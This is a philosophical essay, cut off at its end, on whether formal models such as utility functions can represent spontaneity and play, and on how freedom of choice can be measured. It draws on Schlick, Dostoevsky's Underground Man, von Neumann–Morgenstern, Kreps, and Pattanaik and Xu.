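# Spontaneity, Play and the Limits of Formal Models of Value

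## Spontaneity, play and the idea of a utility function

A utility function assigns numbers to a person's options, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, and philosophers use them to explain what makes a choice rational. On the usual view, a rational person acts as though she were maximising utility by picking the option with the highest number.

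Some of what people value is hard to describe as maximising a utility function. A woman walking home turns down a street she doesn't know because she feels like it. Two friends spend an afternoon skimming stones without keeping score. A family deliberately leaves one day of its holiday empty, and would lose something if a relative filled it, even with outings they would all enjoy. In each case, part of the value seems to come from not pursuing a goal, while maximising looks like nothing but the pursuit of one. Whether a utility function, or any other formal model, can represent such values depends a good deal on what one expects the model to do.

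The terms "irrational", "arational" and "transrational" describe different kinds of conduct. Irrational conduct fails by the standards of deliberation, as when someone judges that he ought to go to bed but stays up anyway. An arational action, in the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's term, is one that a person performs intentionally, in the grip of an emotion and for no reason, such as jumping for joy. Transrational conduct has supposedly passed beyond deliberation after mastering it, like the playing of a jazz musician who drilled scales for years and no longer thinks about them. Ordinary play need not be any of these, since the friends at the lake may skim stones for the perfectly good reason that they like it.

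### Schiller, Huizinga and Schlick on play

The best-known philosophical defence of play is *Letters on the Aesthetic Education of Man* (1795), by the German poet and dramatist Friedrich Schiller. It describes two drives in human nature. The sensuous drive aims at life, meaning everything present to the senses, while the formal drive aims at shape, and with it at law and dignity. Both are in earnest, and both constrain us, the first through need and the second through duty. When they work together, each makes the other less constraining. Duty, for example, stops feeling like compulsion once a person is also inclined to do it. Schiller called this union the play drive. He held that its object is beauty, and concluded that a human being "is only completely a man when he plays".

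Schiller's model of play was the Greek gods, whom their worshippers had freed from every purpose, duty and care. He did not mean games such as cards or skittles, and he warned that the games in fashion mostly concern our material state. Two people throwing stones at a lake are far from this ideal, but part of his thought still applies to them: play matters because nothing inside or outside the player forces it.

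In *Homo Ludens* (1938), the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga identified five features of play: it is free, it stands outside ordinary life, it has its own place and duration, it creates and requires order, and it has no connection with material interest or profit. Because play requires order, a chess player who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess. Play in Huizinga's sense therefore differs from whim, which has no rules, and a model that accounts for one may not account for the other.

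Moritz Schlick, a central figure in logical positivism, made the boldest claim of the three when he located the meaning of life in play in his essay "On the Meaning of Life" (1927). *Moritz Schlick on the value of play* (Pollard, 2021) sets out his argument. Schlick held that bare existence has no value, so a life needs some content to give it meaning. He argued that work fills most of our days and that most work serves to keep us alive. We therefore work to live and live to work, without ever reaching anything worth having for itself. He defined work as any activity a person undertakes solely to achieve a purpose outside it, and play as "free, purposeless action", or more exactly action that carries its purpose within itself. Such activity is called autotelic. His chief example was the artist, who takes pleasure in shaping the work and produces lasting value partly by accident.

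Schlick denied that the meaning of life is pleasure because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, he thought that pleasure leads to satiety and boredom, and that human beings are active creatures unsuited to a life of idle enjoyment. Happiness was still central to his ethics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick* explains that he understood it as the elated fulfilment that accompanies actions people do for their own sake. He concluded that the meaning of life is youth, and he counted as young anyone, whatever their age, who turns work into play.

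Aristotle had taken nearly the opposite view. He argued that we play in order to rest and rest in order to be active again, so play, like work, is a means to leisure. Pollard thinks the conflict is only apparent, because the same activity can be play or something else depending on how a person engages in it. Her example, taken from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, is Rico Medellin, an assembly-line worker who performed the same operation almost six hundred times a day. Each operation was supposed to take forty-three seconds. He treated the task as a runner treats a race, and after five years his best average for a day was twenty-eight seconds. Pollard counts this as play, although she grants that Schlick might not have had anyone like Medellin in mind.

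A formal model of play that only assigns a number to each activity cannot distinguish Medellin from a bored colleague at the next station, because both perform the same operation. The model would also have to describe how each of them works. Medellin was also trying to minimise a number, which is a form of maximising. Players do sometimes maximise, then, so the problem with maximising as an account of play must lie elsewhere.

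### From preferences to numbers

The formal theory starts from preferences and derives the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives two conditions for ranking a set of options:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first. If both hold, she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.

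A utility function can represent her ranking of a finite set of options if and only if both conditions hold. The function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as 1, 2 and 300.

Both conditions are open to dispute. Many philosophers think a rational person need not be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking transitivity. The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone swaps A for B, then B for C, and then pays a little to swap C for A. She ends up with A again but less money, even though each trade followed her own preferences.

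Ordinal utilities are not enough to compare gambles by their average utility. An even gamble between options with utilities 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and one between options with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the preferences among the four options unchanged, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

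John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by asking about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of prizes with a probability for each. They kept completeness and transitivity and required two further things, which in a common modern version run as follows:

- Continuity: if someone prefers C to B and B to A, then some lottery between C and A is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
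- Independence: if she prefers A to B, then she prefers any lottery containing A to the same lottery with B in A's place.

Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. A person who likes a coin toss better than either of its prizes violates this axiom.

The encyclopedia illustrates the measurement with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and the utility of Cardiff at 1. We then offer her a lottery between those two cities and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she likes the lottery exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. This sum of utilities, each weighted by its probability, is the lottery's expected utility.

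From these three numbers, one can work out what she should prefer between other gambles. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375. A 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4, so she should prefer it. The scale is arbitrary, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam were assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4, and the two gambles would have expected utilities of 2.5 and 2.6, in the same order as before.

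A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved this for expected utility, using the four axioms above, and showed that the function is unique apart from its zero and unit.

The theorem does not establish that real people obey the axioms, or that those who do have ever calculated anything. It also does not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may have identical utility numbers for Cardiff even though one would be delighted to go there and the other considers it the least bad option. The theorem places no limit on what people may care about, either. The axioms do not refer to pleasure, self-interest or planning, and a person who ranks an idle afternoon above a productive one can satisfy all four. Any conflict between utility theory and play therefore does not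 come from the theorem alone.

### Utility as summary and as source

Much of the suspicion that utility is the wrong idea for play comes from an older meaning of the word. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Pleasure, Happiness and Fulfillment* traces how that meaning changed. For Jeremy Bentham, utility was an object's tendency to produce pleasure or some other benefit. For the economist William Stanley Jevons, writing in 1871, it was something in the person, a sum of pleasure and of pain prevented. Later economists removed the psychology, and in modern textbooks a utility function is only a mathematical representation of a person's preferences, which an observer may infer from her choices.

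On the older reading, utility is the source of preference, so the traveller prefers Cardiff because it will give her more utility. The newer reading treats utility as a summary of her preferences, and Cardiff has the higher number because she prefers it. Explaining her choice by Cardiff's higher utility is then more or less circular, since the higher number only records that she prefers Cardiff.

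The dispute continues, but it now concerns mental states in general rather than just pleasure. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers tend to hold the first and economists the second. Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how people choose, but that the behaviouristic one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists even on description, arguing that people who want everyday psychological explanations of choice should still read the preferences in a decision model as facts about behaviour.

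The choice of reading matters a great deal for play. If the friends skim stones for the sake of some quantity that the skimming produces, then by Schlick's definition they are working. The summary reading avoids this result because it allows that they skim stones for the sake of skimming. On this reading, the number records that they preferred skimming to going home but does not explain why.

### Elegant and complicated functions

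People who say that a utility function can represent anything and people who say that none could represent play may be talking about different functions. The first group may mean an arbitrarily complicated function, which may have a separate entry for every occasion, while the second may mean an elegant one, with a few general terms that apply across many choices.

Someone might drink coffee on Sunday, tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and tea on Wednesday, always with both in the cupboard. No function that gives tea one fixed number and coffee a lower one can reproduce this. A function over finer options can, by scoring "tea on Monday" 1 and "coffee on Monday" 0, "coffee on Tuesday" 1 and "tea on Tuesday" 0, and so on through the week. Because such a table could fit any sequence of drinks, it cannot predict Thursday's. Saving the theory by describing the outcomes more finely is called redescription.

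Another function uses three numbers. Tea is worth 3, coffee is worth 2, and whichever drink the person did not have the day before gets a bonus of 2. On Monday, after Sunday's coffee, tea scores 5 and coffee scores 2. On Tuesday, coffee scores 4 and tea scores 3. Tea wins again on Wednesday, and the function implies that she will choose coffee on Thursday. That prediction could turn out to be false, which is a point in the function's favour. The function also describes the drinker in a recognisable way, as someone who prefers tea but likes a change.

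The Institute for New Economic Thinking compares adding special distinctions with the epicycles of Ptolemaic astronomy, the extra circles astronomers added to their model of the heavens. It argues that the more distinctions a utility function needs, the emptier the framework becomes. This seems right about the weekly table but too harsh as a general rule, because people are complicated and the bonus for a change was itself an extra distinction. A new term is worth adding if it helps explain choices beyond the case that prompted it.

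### Fit, prediction, explanation and guidance

There are four tests of a model of someone's values: fit (whether it reproduces the choices the person has made), prediction (whether it correctly predicts new ones), explanation (whether it shows why she makes them) and guidance (whether someone who adopts the model as a goal will obtain the value by doing so).

The weekly table of drinks fits the choices already made but doesn't predict new ones. A model can also predict without explaining. The Institute for New Economic Thinking describes a person who gives up an exciting job in another city to look after an ailing parent. A ranking that puts the parent above the job fits her choice, and it may correctly predict that she will turn down the next offer too. But it leaves out her attraction to the job and the conviction that overrode it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll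 and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people act on reasons and use thick evaluative concepts (such as "kind" or "cruel", which describe and judge at once) that a bare ranking does not contain.

Play and spontaneity cause formal models the most trouble on the test of guidance, because a model can pass the other tests and still fail this one. Suppose a retired teacher has an hour free most evenings, when he can watch television, practise a set piece, or improvise on the piano with no aim in mind. He watches television when his daughter needs the piano, practises when he has a lesson the next day, and otherwise always improvises. A function that assigns improvising a utility of 3, practice 2 and television 1, and adds 2 to practice when he has a lesson the next day, fits every evening of the month and will probably fit the next month's too.

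His neighbour, a tense and conscientious player, wants what he has and adopts the function as her goal. At the end of each phrase she asks whether it was aimless enough, or whether another phrase would have been more so. Asking this stops her hands from wandering. She ends up practising aimlessness, which scores 2 at best, and the harder she tries, the less she gets. The numbers still describe the teacher correctly. She might do better by arranging the conditions, for instance playing late in the evening with the sheet music shut away, but only if she forgets the function once she sits down.

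Decision theorists have an answer to the charge that their theory gives the neighbour bad advice. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* stresses that the theory proposes expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. Rational people act as if they maximise it, even if they have never heard of it. But this answer concedes that the theory gave her no advice about how to play. The theory has even less to offer her on the summary reading, in which utility only measures preference and choice reveals preference. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, in its account of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, reports that the theory can then do little more than tell an agent to make her preferences consistent with one another, and the neighbour's already were.

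## Dostoevsky's Underground Man and choosing against one's own advantage

The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) is a forty-year-old former clerk who is spiteful, idle and painfully self-conscious. Dostoevsky never names him, so readers call him the Underground Man. In the first part of the book he argues with imaginary opponents who think that science will one day work out what is good for everybody, and that everybody will then choose it. Even if they have calculated correctly, he says, people would sooner wreck their own lives than live by the result. He could follow a table of his own interests but does not want to, unlike the pianist, who took her neighbour's utility function as a goal and found that she could not follow it.

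### Chernyshevsky and rational egoism

Dostoevsky was answering Nikolai Chernyshevsky, the leader of radical opinion in Russia, whose doctrine was called rational egoism. Young (2012) identifies Dostoevsky's targets as the essay "The Anthropological Principle in Philosophy" and the novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863). The novel's heroine founds a cooperative of seamstresses and dreams of a future society with a Crystal Palace of glass and iron, like the one in London. Its heroes are young doctors who rescue daughters from forced marriages but insist that only self-interest moves them. "Be honorable, that is, calculate carefully," one of them advises. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped* that they see no conflict between self-interest and helping others, because they think people by nature desire the happiness of others above all.

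The philosopher James Scanlan's *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky’s Notes from Underground* (1999) examines rational egoism. The Atlas Society's *Dostoevsky, Nietzsche, and Ayn Rand's Moral Triad* (1999), a summary of the article by admirers of Ayn Rand's version of egoism, reports that Scanlan found two claims in the doctrine. Psychological egoism holds that people necessarily pursue whatever they believe to be in their best interest, while normative egoism holds that they ought to. The two claims are in tension, since there is little point in telling people that they ought to do what they cannot help doing. The rational egoists also assumed that objective facts determine a person's true interests and that pursuing them harms no one else.

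Critics disagree about whether the Underground Man has a real argument against any of this. Joseph Frank, Dostoevsky's biographer, thought he accepts determinism with his intellect and revolts against it with his feelings, so his protest has no rational basis. Scanlan finds a reasoned case in the speeches. On his reading, the Underground Man denies both that the egoists know people's true interests and that those interests harmonise. The Underground Man's nastiness is also evidence, because Dostoevsky wanted to set a "genuine believable Russian egoist" beside Chernyshevsky's kindly ones.

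Dostoevsky did not recommend living like his narrator. Farrell quotes Dostoevsky's complaint that the censors left in the blasphemies but cut the passage where he deduced from them the need for faith and Christ. The narrator himself swears in chapter XI that he does not believe a word he has written, but his arguments are still worth considering.

### The argument of chapters VII to X

The Underground Man begins Chapter VII by disputing that people do wrong only because they misunderstand their interests. History, he says, contains millions of cases of people who understood their interests and knowingly acted against them, apparently because they disliked the beaten path. His opponents could answer that these people must have gained something. He claims that statisticians and economists, who count prosperity, wealth, freedom and peace as advantages, have left out one for which a person will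 give up all the others if necessary. He anticipates the objection that this is still an advantage, and replies that it is a peculiar one because it breaks down every classification.

He then imagines that the scientists have finished their work. They have taught people that they have no will of their own and that each person is something like a piano key, played by the laws of nature. They have tabulated all human actions like logarithms, up to 108,000, and there are no more adventures, because every question already has an answer. People build the Palace of Crystal. Then, he predicts, some gentleman with an ironical face will put his hands on his hips and propose kicking the whole thing over so that everyone can live by their own foolish will again, and he will find followers. The advantage missing from the list is a person's own free choice, however capricious, which the Underground Man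 calls the "most advantageous advantage".

In chapter VIII the Underground Man's opponents object that choice obeys laws too, so science can include it in the table. He answers that a man who had the formula for his desires would stop desiring, since nobody wants to choose by rule. He also thinks people would fight back. A man with nothing to do but sleep, eat cakes and continue the species would risk the cakes to prove that he is not a piano key. If science proved that he was one, he would cause chaos and suffering to make his point. If scientists could calculate the chaos as well, he would go mad on purpose to be rid of the reason their calculations rely on.

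The Underground Man says that free choice need not be harmful. It can agree with reason, and may be better when it does. But he thinks people want the right to desire even something very stupid, without being obliged to desire only sensible things.

In chapter IX the Underground Man asks why anyone should want the scientists to succeed. He suggests that people may like building more than living in what they have built, as a chess player may love the game and not its end. Once they are certain that twice two makes four, they have nothing left to look for. In chapter X he rejects the crystal palace because nobody could stick out his tongue at it, even in secret. But he adds that he isn't especially fond of sticking out his tongue, and would gladly let someone cut it off if the world could be arranged so that he never wanted to stick it out again. He seems to fall back on defiance because he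 has found nothing he could accept.

These chapters conflate making one's own choice with proving wrong anyone who claims to know what one will choose. A person might value either, but the second is much easier to put into numbers.

### A man who defies predictions

Suppose the Underground Man can choose act a, which is worth 10 to him, or act b, which is worth 6. Someone announces which act he will choose, and he gains an extra d if he proves the announcement wrong.

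| Value of d | Announcement | Worth of a | Worth of b | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "a" | 10 | 9 | a |
| 3 | "b" | 13 | 6 | a |
| 5 | "a" | 10 | 11 | b |
| 5 | "b" | 15 | 6 | a |

The announcement "a" comes true when d = 3, but neither announcement comes true when d = 5. The threshold is 4, the difference in worth between the acts. More generally, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a person "contrapredictive" if surprising the predictor is worth more to that person than the gap between their best and worst options.

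Keeping the prediction secret does not always help. Suppose that the man knows everything the predictor knows and has time to do the same calculations. If this information implied that he would do a, he would work that out and do b. True information therefore cannot imply that he will do a, and the same holds for b. This leaves the predictor with no reliable prediction to make, even in a sealed envelope. A predictor who discovers some further fact can succeed until the man learns it too. Scriven compares this with Gödel's theorem, which shows that a mathematical system of a certain kind always has some formula it cannot prove, even after it is strengthened. The Underground Man's threats follow a similar pattern, since each time his opponents add his latest defiance to the table, he thinks of another.

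A utility function can still represent him. One function of the act and the announcement, with the values 10, 11, 15 and 6, fits his choices at d = 5 exactly and also predicts them. An onlooker who knows the function and hears the announcement "a" can expect b, and with only two acts available the man cannot prove both the announcer and the onlooker wrong. Only the announcer has a problem, because any unconditional prediction told to the man will turn out false.

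Announcing odds may work better. Let d be 5 again, and let his bonus for an act be d times the probability that the forecaster gave to the other act. If the forecaster announces a 90 per cent chance of a, then a is worth 10 + 5 × 0.1 = 10.5, and b is worth 6 + 5 × 0.9 = 10.5. He is indifferent, so the forecast can be correct. He would prefer b if the announced chance of a were higher, and a if it were lower. For any d above 4, he is indifferent when the announced chance of a is 1/2 + 2/d, which falls towards 50 per cent as his taste for defiance grows.

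Indifference allows him to do a nine times in ten, but it does not make him do so. He would need something like a loaded coin, and no reason to use one. Scriven denied that odds give the predictor any escape, because a contrapredictive person can falsify them too: told that he will do something r per cent of the time, he does it 100 − r per cent of the time. (At 50 per cent he would have to pick some other figure.)

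Whether this reply works depends on what the man enjoys. In the example, he enjoys doing the act that the forecaster thought unlikely. Suppose instead that he enjoys departing from the announced odds, and gains a bonus of 5 times the gap between the announced chance that he does a and the actual chance. Matching the 90 per cent forecast now brings him 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, with no bonus. Doing a for certain brings 10 + 5 × 0.1 = 10.5, and doing b for certain brings 6 + 5 × 0.9 = 10.5, so he will not match this forecast or any other that the forecaster might announce.

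### Public predictions

Economists have faced this problem on a larger scale, since a published forecast of a price or an election may change the behaviour it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can still be correct in principle, and Herbert Simon argued the same in a paper on election polls that year.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains how a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, with no sudden jumps.

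Suppose some voters turn to whichever candidate seems to be losing. If one candidate is forecast to get 80 per cent of the vote, she gets 50 per cent, and if she is forecast to get 40 per cent, she gets 70. If the effect is linear between these points, a forecast of 60 per cent will be exactly right.

The theorem does not cover the Underground Man on his own, because his reaction jumps. As the announced chance of a passes 90 per cent, he switches from always doing a to always doing b, and a forecast of exactly 90 per cent can be correct only because he is indifferent at that point. In a large crowd of people with different values of d, people would switch at different points. The share doing a would then fall gradually as the announced share rose, and at some figure the two shares would be equal.

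A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecasters would need to know R, including how far people will believe them. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. By contrast, Perdomo (2025) uses recent techniques in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* to argue that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them.

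All of this work concerns social outcomes, which one defiant person hardly changes. The Underground Man can falsify a flat prediction about himself, but planners who only need to know how much bread a city will eat could tolerate that.

### Redescription and its price

The function with four values relies on redescription, because it treats "b, against the prediction" as a different outcome from "b, as predicted". (The economist Amartya Sen's "comprehensive outcomes", which include how a result came about, allow similar distinctions.) The Underground Man imagines his opponents making this reply, that free choice is still an advantage. He seems to have been wrong to think that no list of advantages could include it.

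One version of his claim is still a problem for expected utility theory. He says that people want independent choice whatever they must give up for it. Taken literally, this means he prefers freedom with cakes to freedom without cakes, and freedom without cakes to cakes without freedom, and he will not accept even the slightest risk of losing his freedom to get the cakes. No lottery between the best and worst of these is then exactly as good to him as the middle option, so his preferences violate the continuity axiom and no expected utility function can represent them. But he also says that choice matters more than other advantages "in certain cases", which suggests that d is large but finite.

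Redescribing outcomes can also go so far that the axioms no longer rule anything out. The victim of the money pump prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Her circle of preferences disappears if we count A chosen over C as a different outcome from A turned down for B. If we label every outcome with the choice in which it came up, no outcome ever appears in two choices, so no two choices can conflict, and any conduct fits some utility function.

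The bonus for defiance does make predictions that an experimenter could check. If a is worth 10 and d is 5, the Underground Man should defy the announcement "a" when the alternative is worth 6, but not when it is worth 3, since 3 + 5 is less than 10. Still, the axioms don't require anyone to stop at distinctions like this one.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on how finely outcomes can be distinguished, which he illustrated with a character named Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when offered home or the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences form a circle unless staying at home after refusing the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home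 after refusing Rome. Broome's rule is that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that justifies a preference between them. Whether Maurice is consistent therefore depends on whether cowardice is a good reason for him to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. Under this rule, transitivity again excludes some patterns of preference, but applying it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable.

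Whether the Underground Man is justified in preferring "b, against the prediction" to "b, as predicted" depends on his reason. His favourite is that defiance proves he is not a piano key. This is a poor reason, because anyone who knew his function could have foreseen the defiance. Spite is hardly better. If he goes without tea just to annoy a neighbour who idly remarked that he would have some, it is hard to see what makes the predicted cup worse than any other. Defying planners who intend to run his life is more reasonable, since it might stop them. On Broome's rule, then, the same pattern of choices could be consistent when he faces the planners and inconsistent when he faces the neighbour.

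The Underground Man would object to the rule because it requires judging which desires are sensible, and he wants the right to desire things that are not sensible. But a defender of Broome can grant that it is sensible to want this right. Someone can have good reason to value the freedom to do stupid things without having good reason to do any particular stupid thing.

### Unpredictability as protection

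Garnett's *Freedom and Unpredictability* (2013) gives some support to the case for defying the planners. It starts from the common feeling that a free person must be able to surprise us. But people who could not help being perfectly rational would be much easier to predict than we are. Being unpredictable therefore seems to require some risk of acting irrationally, and it is not obvious why anyone should want that risk. The philosopher Susan Wolf asks why a person should mind being "inescapably sane". The Underground Man plainly does mind, since he would go mad to gain his point.

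Garnett's answer relies on the republican conception of freedom, in which being free means being hard for others to control. To control someone, you have to predict how he will respond to threats and offers. Garnett borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so asks him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can't control him. Garnett stresses that the man's unpredictability protects him, not his irrationality as such. If the robber had a manual of the drug's effects, he could look up how to get the man to open the safe.

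Anyone who knows the Underground Man's utility function can use it to control him. With d = 5, they can get him to do b by announcing that he will do a. The function fits and predicts his choices, but a person who made defiance a goal in order to be independent would give control to whoever made the announcements. He would do better to stop caring what they predict.

Garnett thinks that freedom requires some unpredictability in a person's conduct overall, but not in every act. In another of his examples, the philosopher Peter Singer has lost his mind and will kill your family unless you press a button that sends ten pounds of your money to Oxfam. You press it, as anyone would expect. Garnett also thinks that the protection unpredictability gives is worth the risk of irrationality, up to a point.

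The philosopher Helen Steward, whose theory of free will he was criticising, agreed that pressing the button could be both entirely predictable and your own action. In *Responses* (2013), she contrasts this with attaching your finger to a machine that moves it at the right moment. You might be glad of the machine, but the movement would no longer be something you did, because you would not need care or concentration to get it right. The finger in the machine is much more like a piano key than the predictable person who presses the button herself is. If that is right, the Underground Man could make his own choice even while doing exactly what the table predicted.

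## Measuring freedom of choice by counting options

The Underground Man may be able to make his own choice while doing exactly what the table predicts, but presumably only if he could have chosen something else. If the planners took away every option except the one he was about to pick, he would still do the same thing. The standard view in economics is that a menu, the set of options a person chooses from, is worth exactly as much as its best option, so on that view he would have lost nothing.

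*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. The standard view treats Jill as equally well off whether civil engineering is the only career open to her or she picks it from a wide range of good careers. Economists who think she is better off with the wider range have to explain why the careers she turned down have value.

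### Flexibility as insurance

In 1979, David Kreps offered an explanation for why people value larger menus. People often choose a menu today and an option from it later, without knowing what they will want by then. A larger menu protects them if their tastes change. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) describe this explanation in their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*.

Suppose the family that leaves one day of its holiday empty has a 60 per cent chance of waking up energetic, in which case a boat trip would be worth 10 to them and a museum 4. Otherwise they will wake up tired, and the boat trip would be worth 2 and the museum 8. Booking the boat in advance has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and booking the museum 5.6. If they keep both open, they can take the boat when energetic and the museum when tired, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Keeping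 both open is therefore worth 2.4 more than the best booking, but it would add nothing if they were certain to wake up energetic.

Kreps proved that a complete and transitive ranking of menus can be described in this way if it meets two conditions. First, a menu must never be worse than a smaller menu it contains. Second, if adding certain options to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a larger menu that contains it must also make that larger menu no better.

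The states of mind in this description may be fictional. Barberà and Birgit Grodal showed that someone with stable tastes can also want flexibility, because some options may disappear before she chooses. A diner might prefer a long menu because her appetite varies, or because the kitchen may run out of fish. Her ranking of restaurants could be the same in both cases, so we can't tell which explanation is right by fitting a model to the ranking.

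Insurance also loses its value when there is nothing left to insure against. Suppose a relative knows the family so well that she can wait until they wake up and then book exactly the outing they would have picked. On Kreps's account they lose nothing. If they still mind, they must care about choosing for some other reason. John Stuart Mill argued that choosing develops a person's faculties, and Robert Nozick that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan. (Nozick's reason does little for a family that wants a day without a plan.)

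### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by freedom alone, leaving aside how much anyone likes the options. They assumed that the ranking is transitive and proposed three axioms:

- No choice: any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- Monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option on its own.
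- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare, and neither does removing an option they share.

This independence axiom concerns menus and is separate from the one for lotteries. Together, the three axioms imply that the freedom a menu offers depends only on how many options it has, though each axiom seems harmless on its own.

The proof begins with menus of the same size. By the no-choice axiom, a menu containing only tea offers the same freedom as a menu containing only coffee. By independence, adding water to both keeps their freedom equal, and so does adding anything else that is on neither menu. Swapping one option for a new one therefore never changes the freedom a menu offers. Since a series of such swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size, all menus of the same size offer the same freedom.

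The next step is to add coffee to a menu that already contains tea. Tea and coffee together offer more freedom than tea alone, by monotonicity. Adding the menu's other options to both sets preserves this ranking, so an extra option always increases freedom.

Finally, a menu of five options offers more freedom than any menu of three. Removing two options from the larger menu leaves three, which offer the same freedom as the smaller menu and less than the original five. The same argument works for any two menus of different sizes.

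Counting options was meant to capture a value separate from getting what one wants, but it also meets Kreps's conditions. Suppose there are three drinks and three equally likely moods, and in each mood a different drink is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. The expected value of a menu is the number of drinks on it divided by three. Someone who counts options because she values freedom for its own sake therefore ranks menus the same way as someone who only wants the right drink and thinks each is equally likely to be it.

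Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" and did not recommend it. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded their result as a sort of impossibility theorem. If three plausible axioms lead to a rule that nobody should accept, at least one of the axioms must be rejected.

In their counterexample, a person who can only take the train has as much freedom as a person who can only take a blue car, since neither has a choice. If each can also take a red car, independence implies that they still have equal freedom, but a choice between a train and a car seems to offer more than a choice between two colours of car.

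Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom, but Foster tested the axioms by weakening them and traced most of the problem to the no-choice axiom. If monotonicity requires only that adding a second option never reduces freedom, the axioms allow one more ranking, in which all menus are equal. If independence is weakened too, so that it applies only to adding options and lets a strict difference become a tie, the axioms also allow counting up to a limit. Three options might then offer more freedom than two, while thirty offer no more than three. None of these rankings distinguishes between a train and a car, because the no-choice axiom ranks all single-option menus equally and the other axioms extend that treatment to larger menus.

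### Counting different kinds of option

One repair, which Pattanaik and Xu proposed in a later paper, is to count groups of similar options, so that two cars count as one and a car and a train count as two. This solves the original problem but ignores how much the groups differ. As van Hees points out, a choice between a blue train and a red bus then offers as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

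Measuring the distance between options brings other difficulties. Marlies Ahlert proposed measuring the whole region that the options span, and Rosenbaum proposed using the distance between the two options furthest apart. Van Hees tests both proposals on political opinions arranged from left to right. Both imply that a country that permits only the two most extreme opinions offers as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything in between. Ahlert accepts this result, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extremes. Van Hees replies that a country that bans only extreme right-wing opinions would then offer less freedom of speech than one that permits only the two extremes.

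Van Hees tried to keep independence while accounting for distance, meaning how much options differ. In his version, if two menus offer equal freedom, adding the same option to both increases freedom more on the menu it is farther from. If one menu offers more freedom, it still does after the addition, as long as the new option is at least as far from that menu as from the other. He first measured the distance from an option to a menu as the distance to the closest option on the menu.

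This measure leads to a contradiction with holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. A menu with only the one-week holiday offers as much freedom as a menu with only the four-week holiday. If the three-week holiday is added to both, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, because three weeks is two weeks away from one but only one week away from four. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option on either menu, so adding it to both leaves {1, 2, 3} with more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added before the three-week one, the same reasoning gives {2, 3, 4} more freedom than {1, 2, 3}. Measuring by the furthest option leads to a similar contradiction. Van Hees explains that both measures fail because they use the distance to only one option on the menu and ignore the distances to the rest.

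### Options that someone might want

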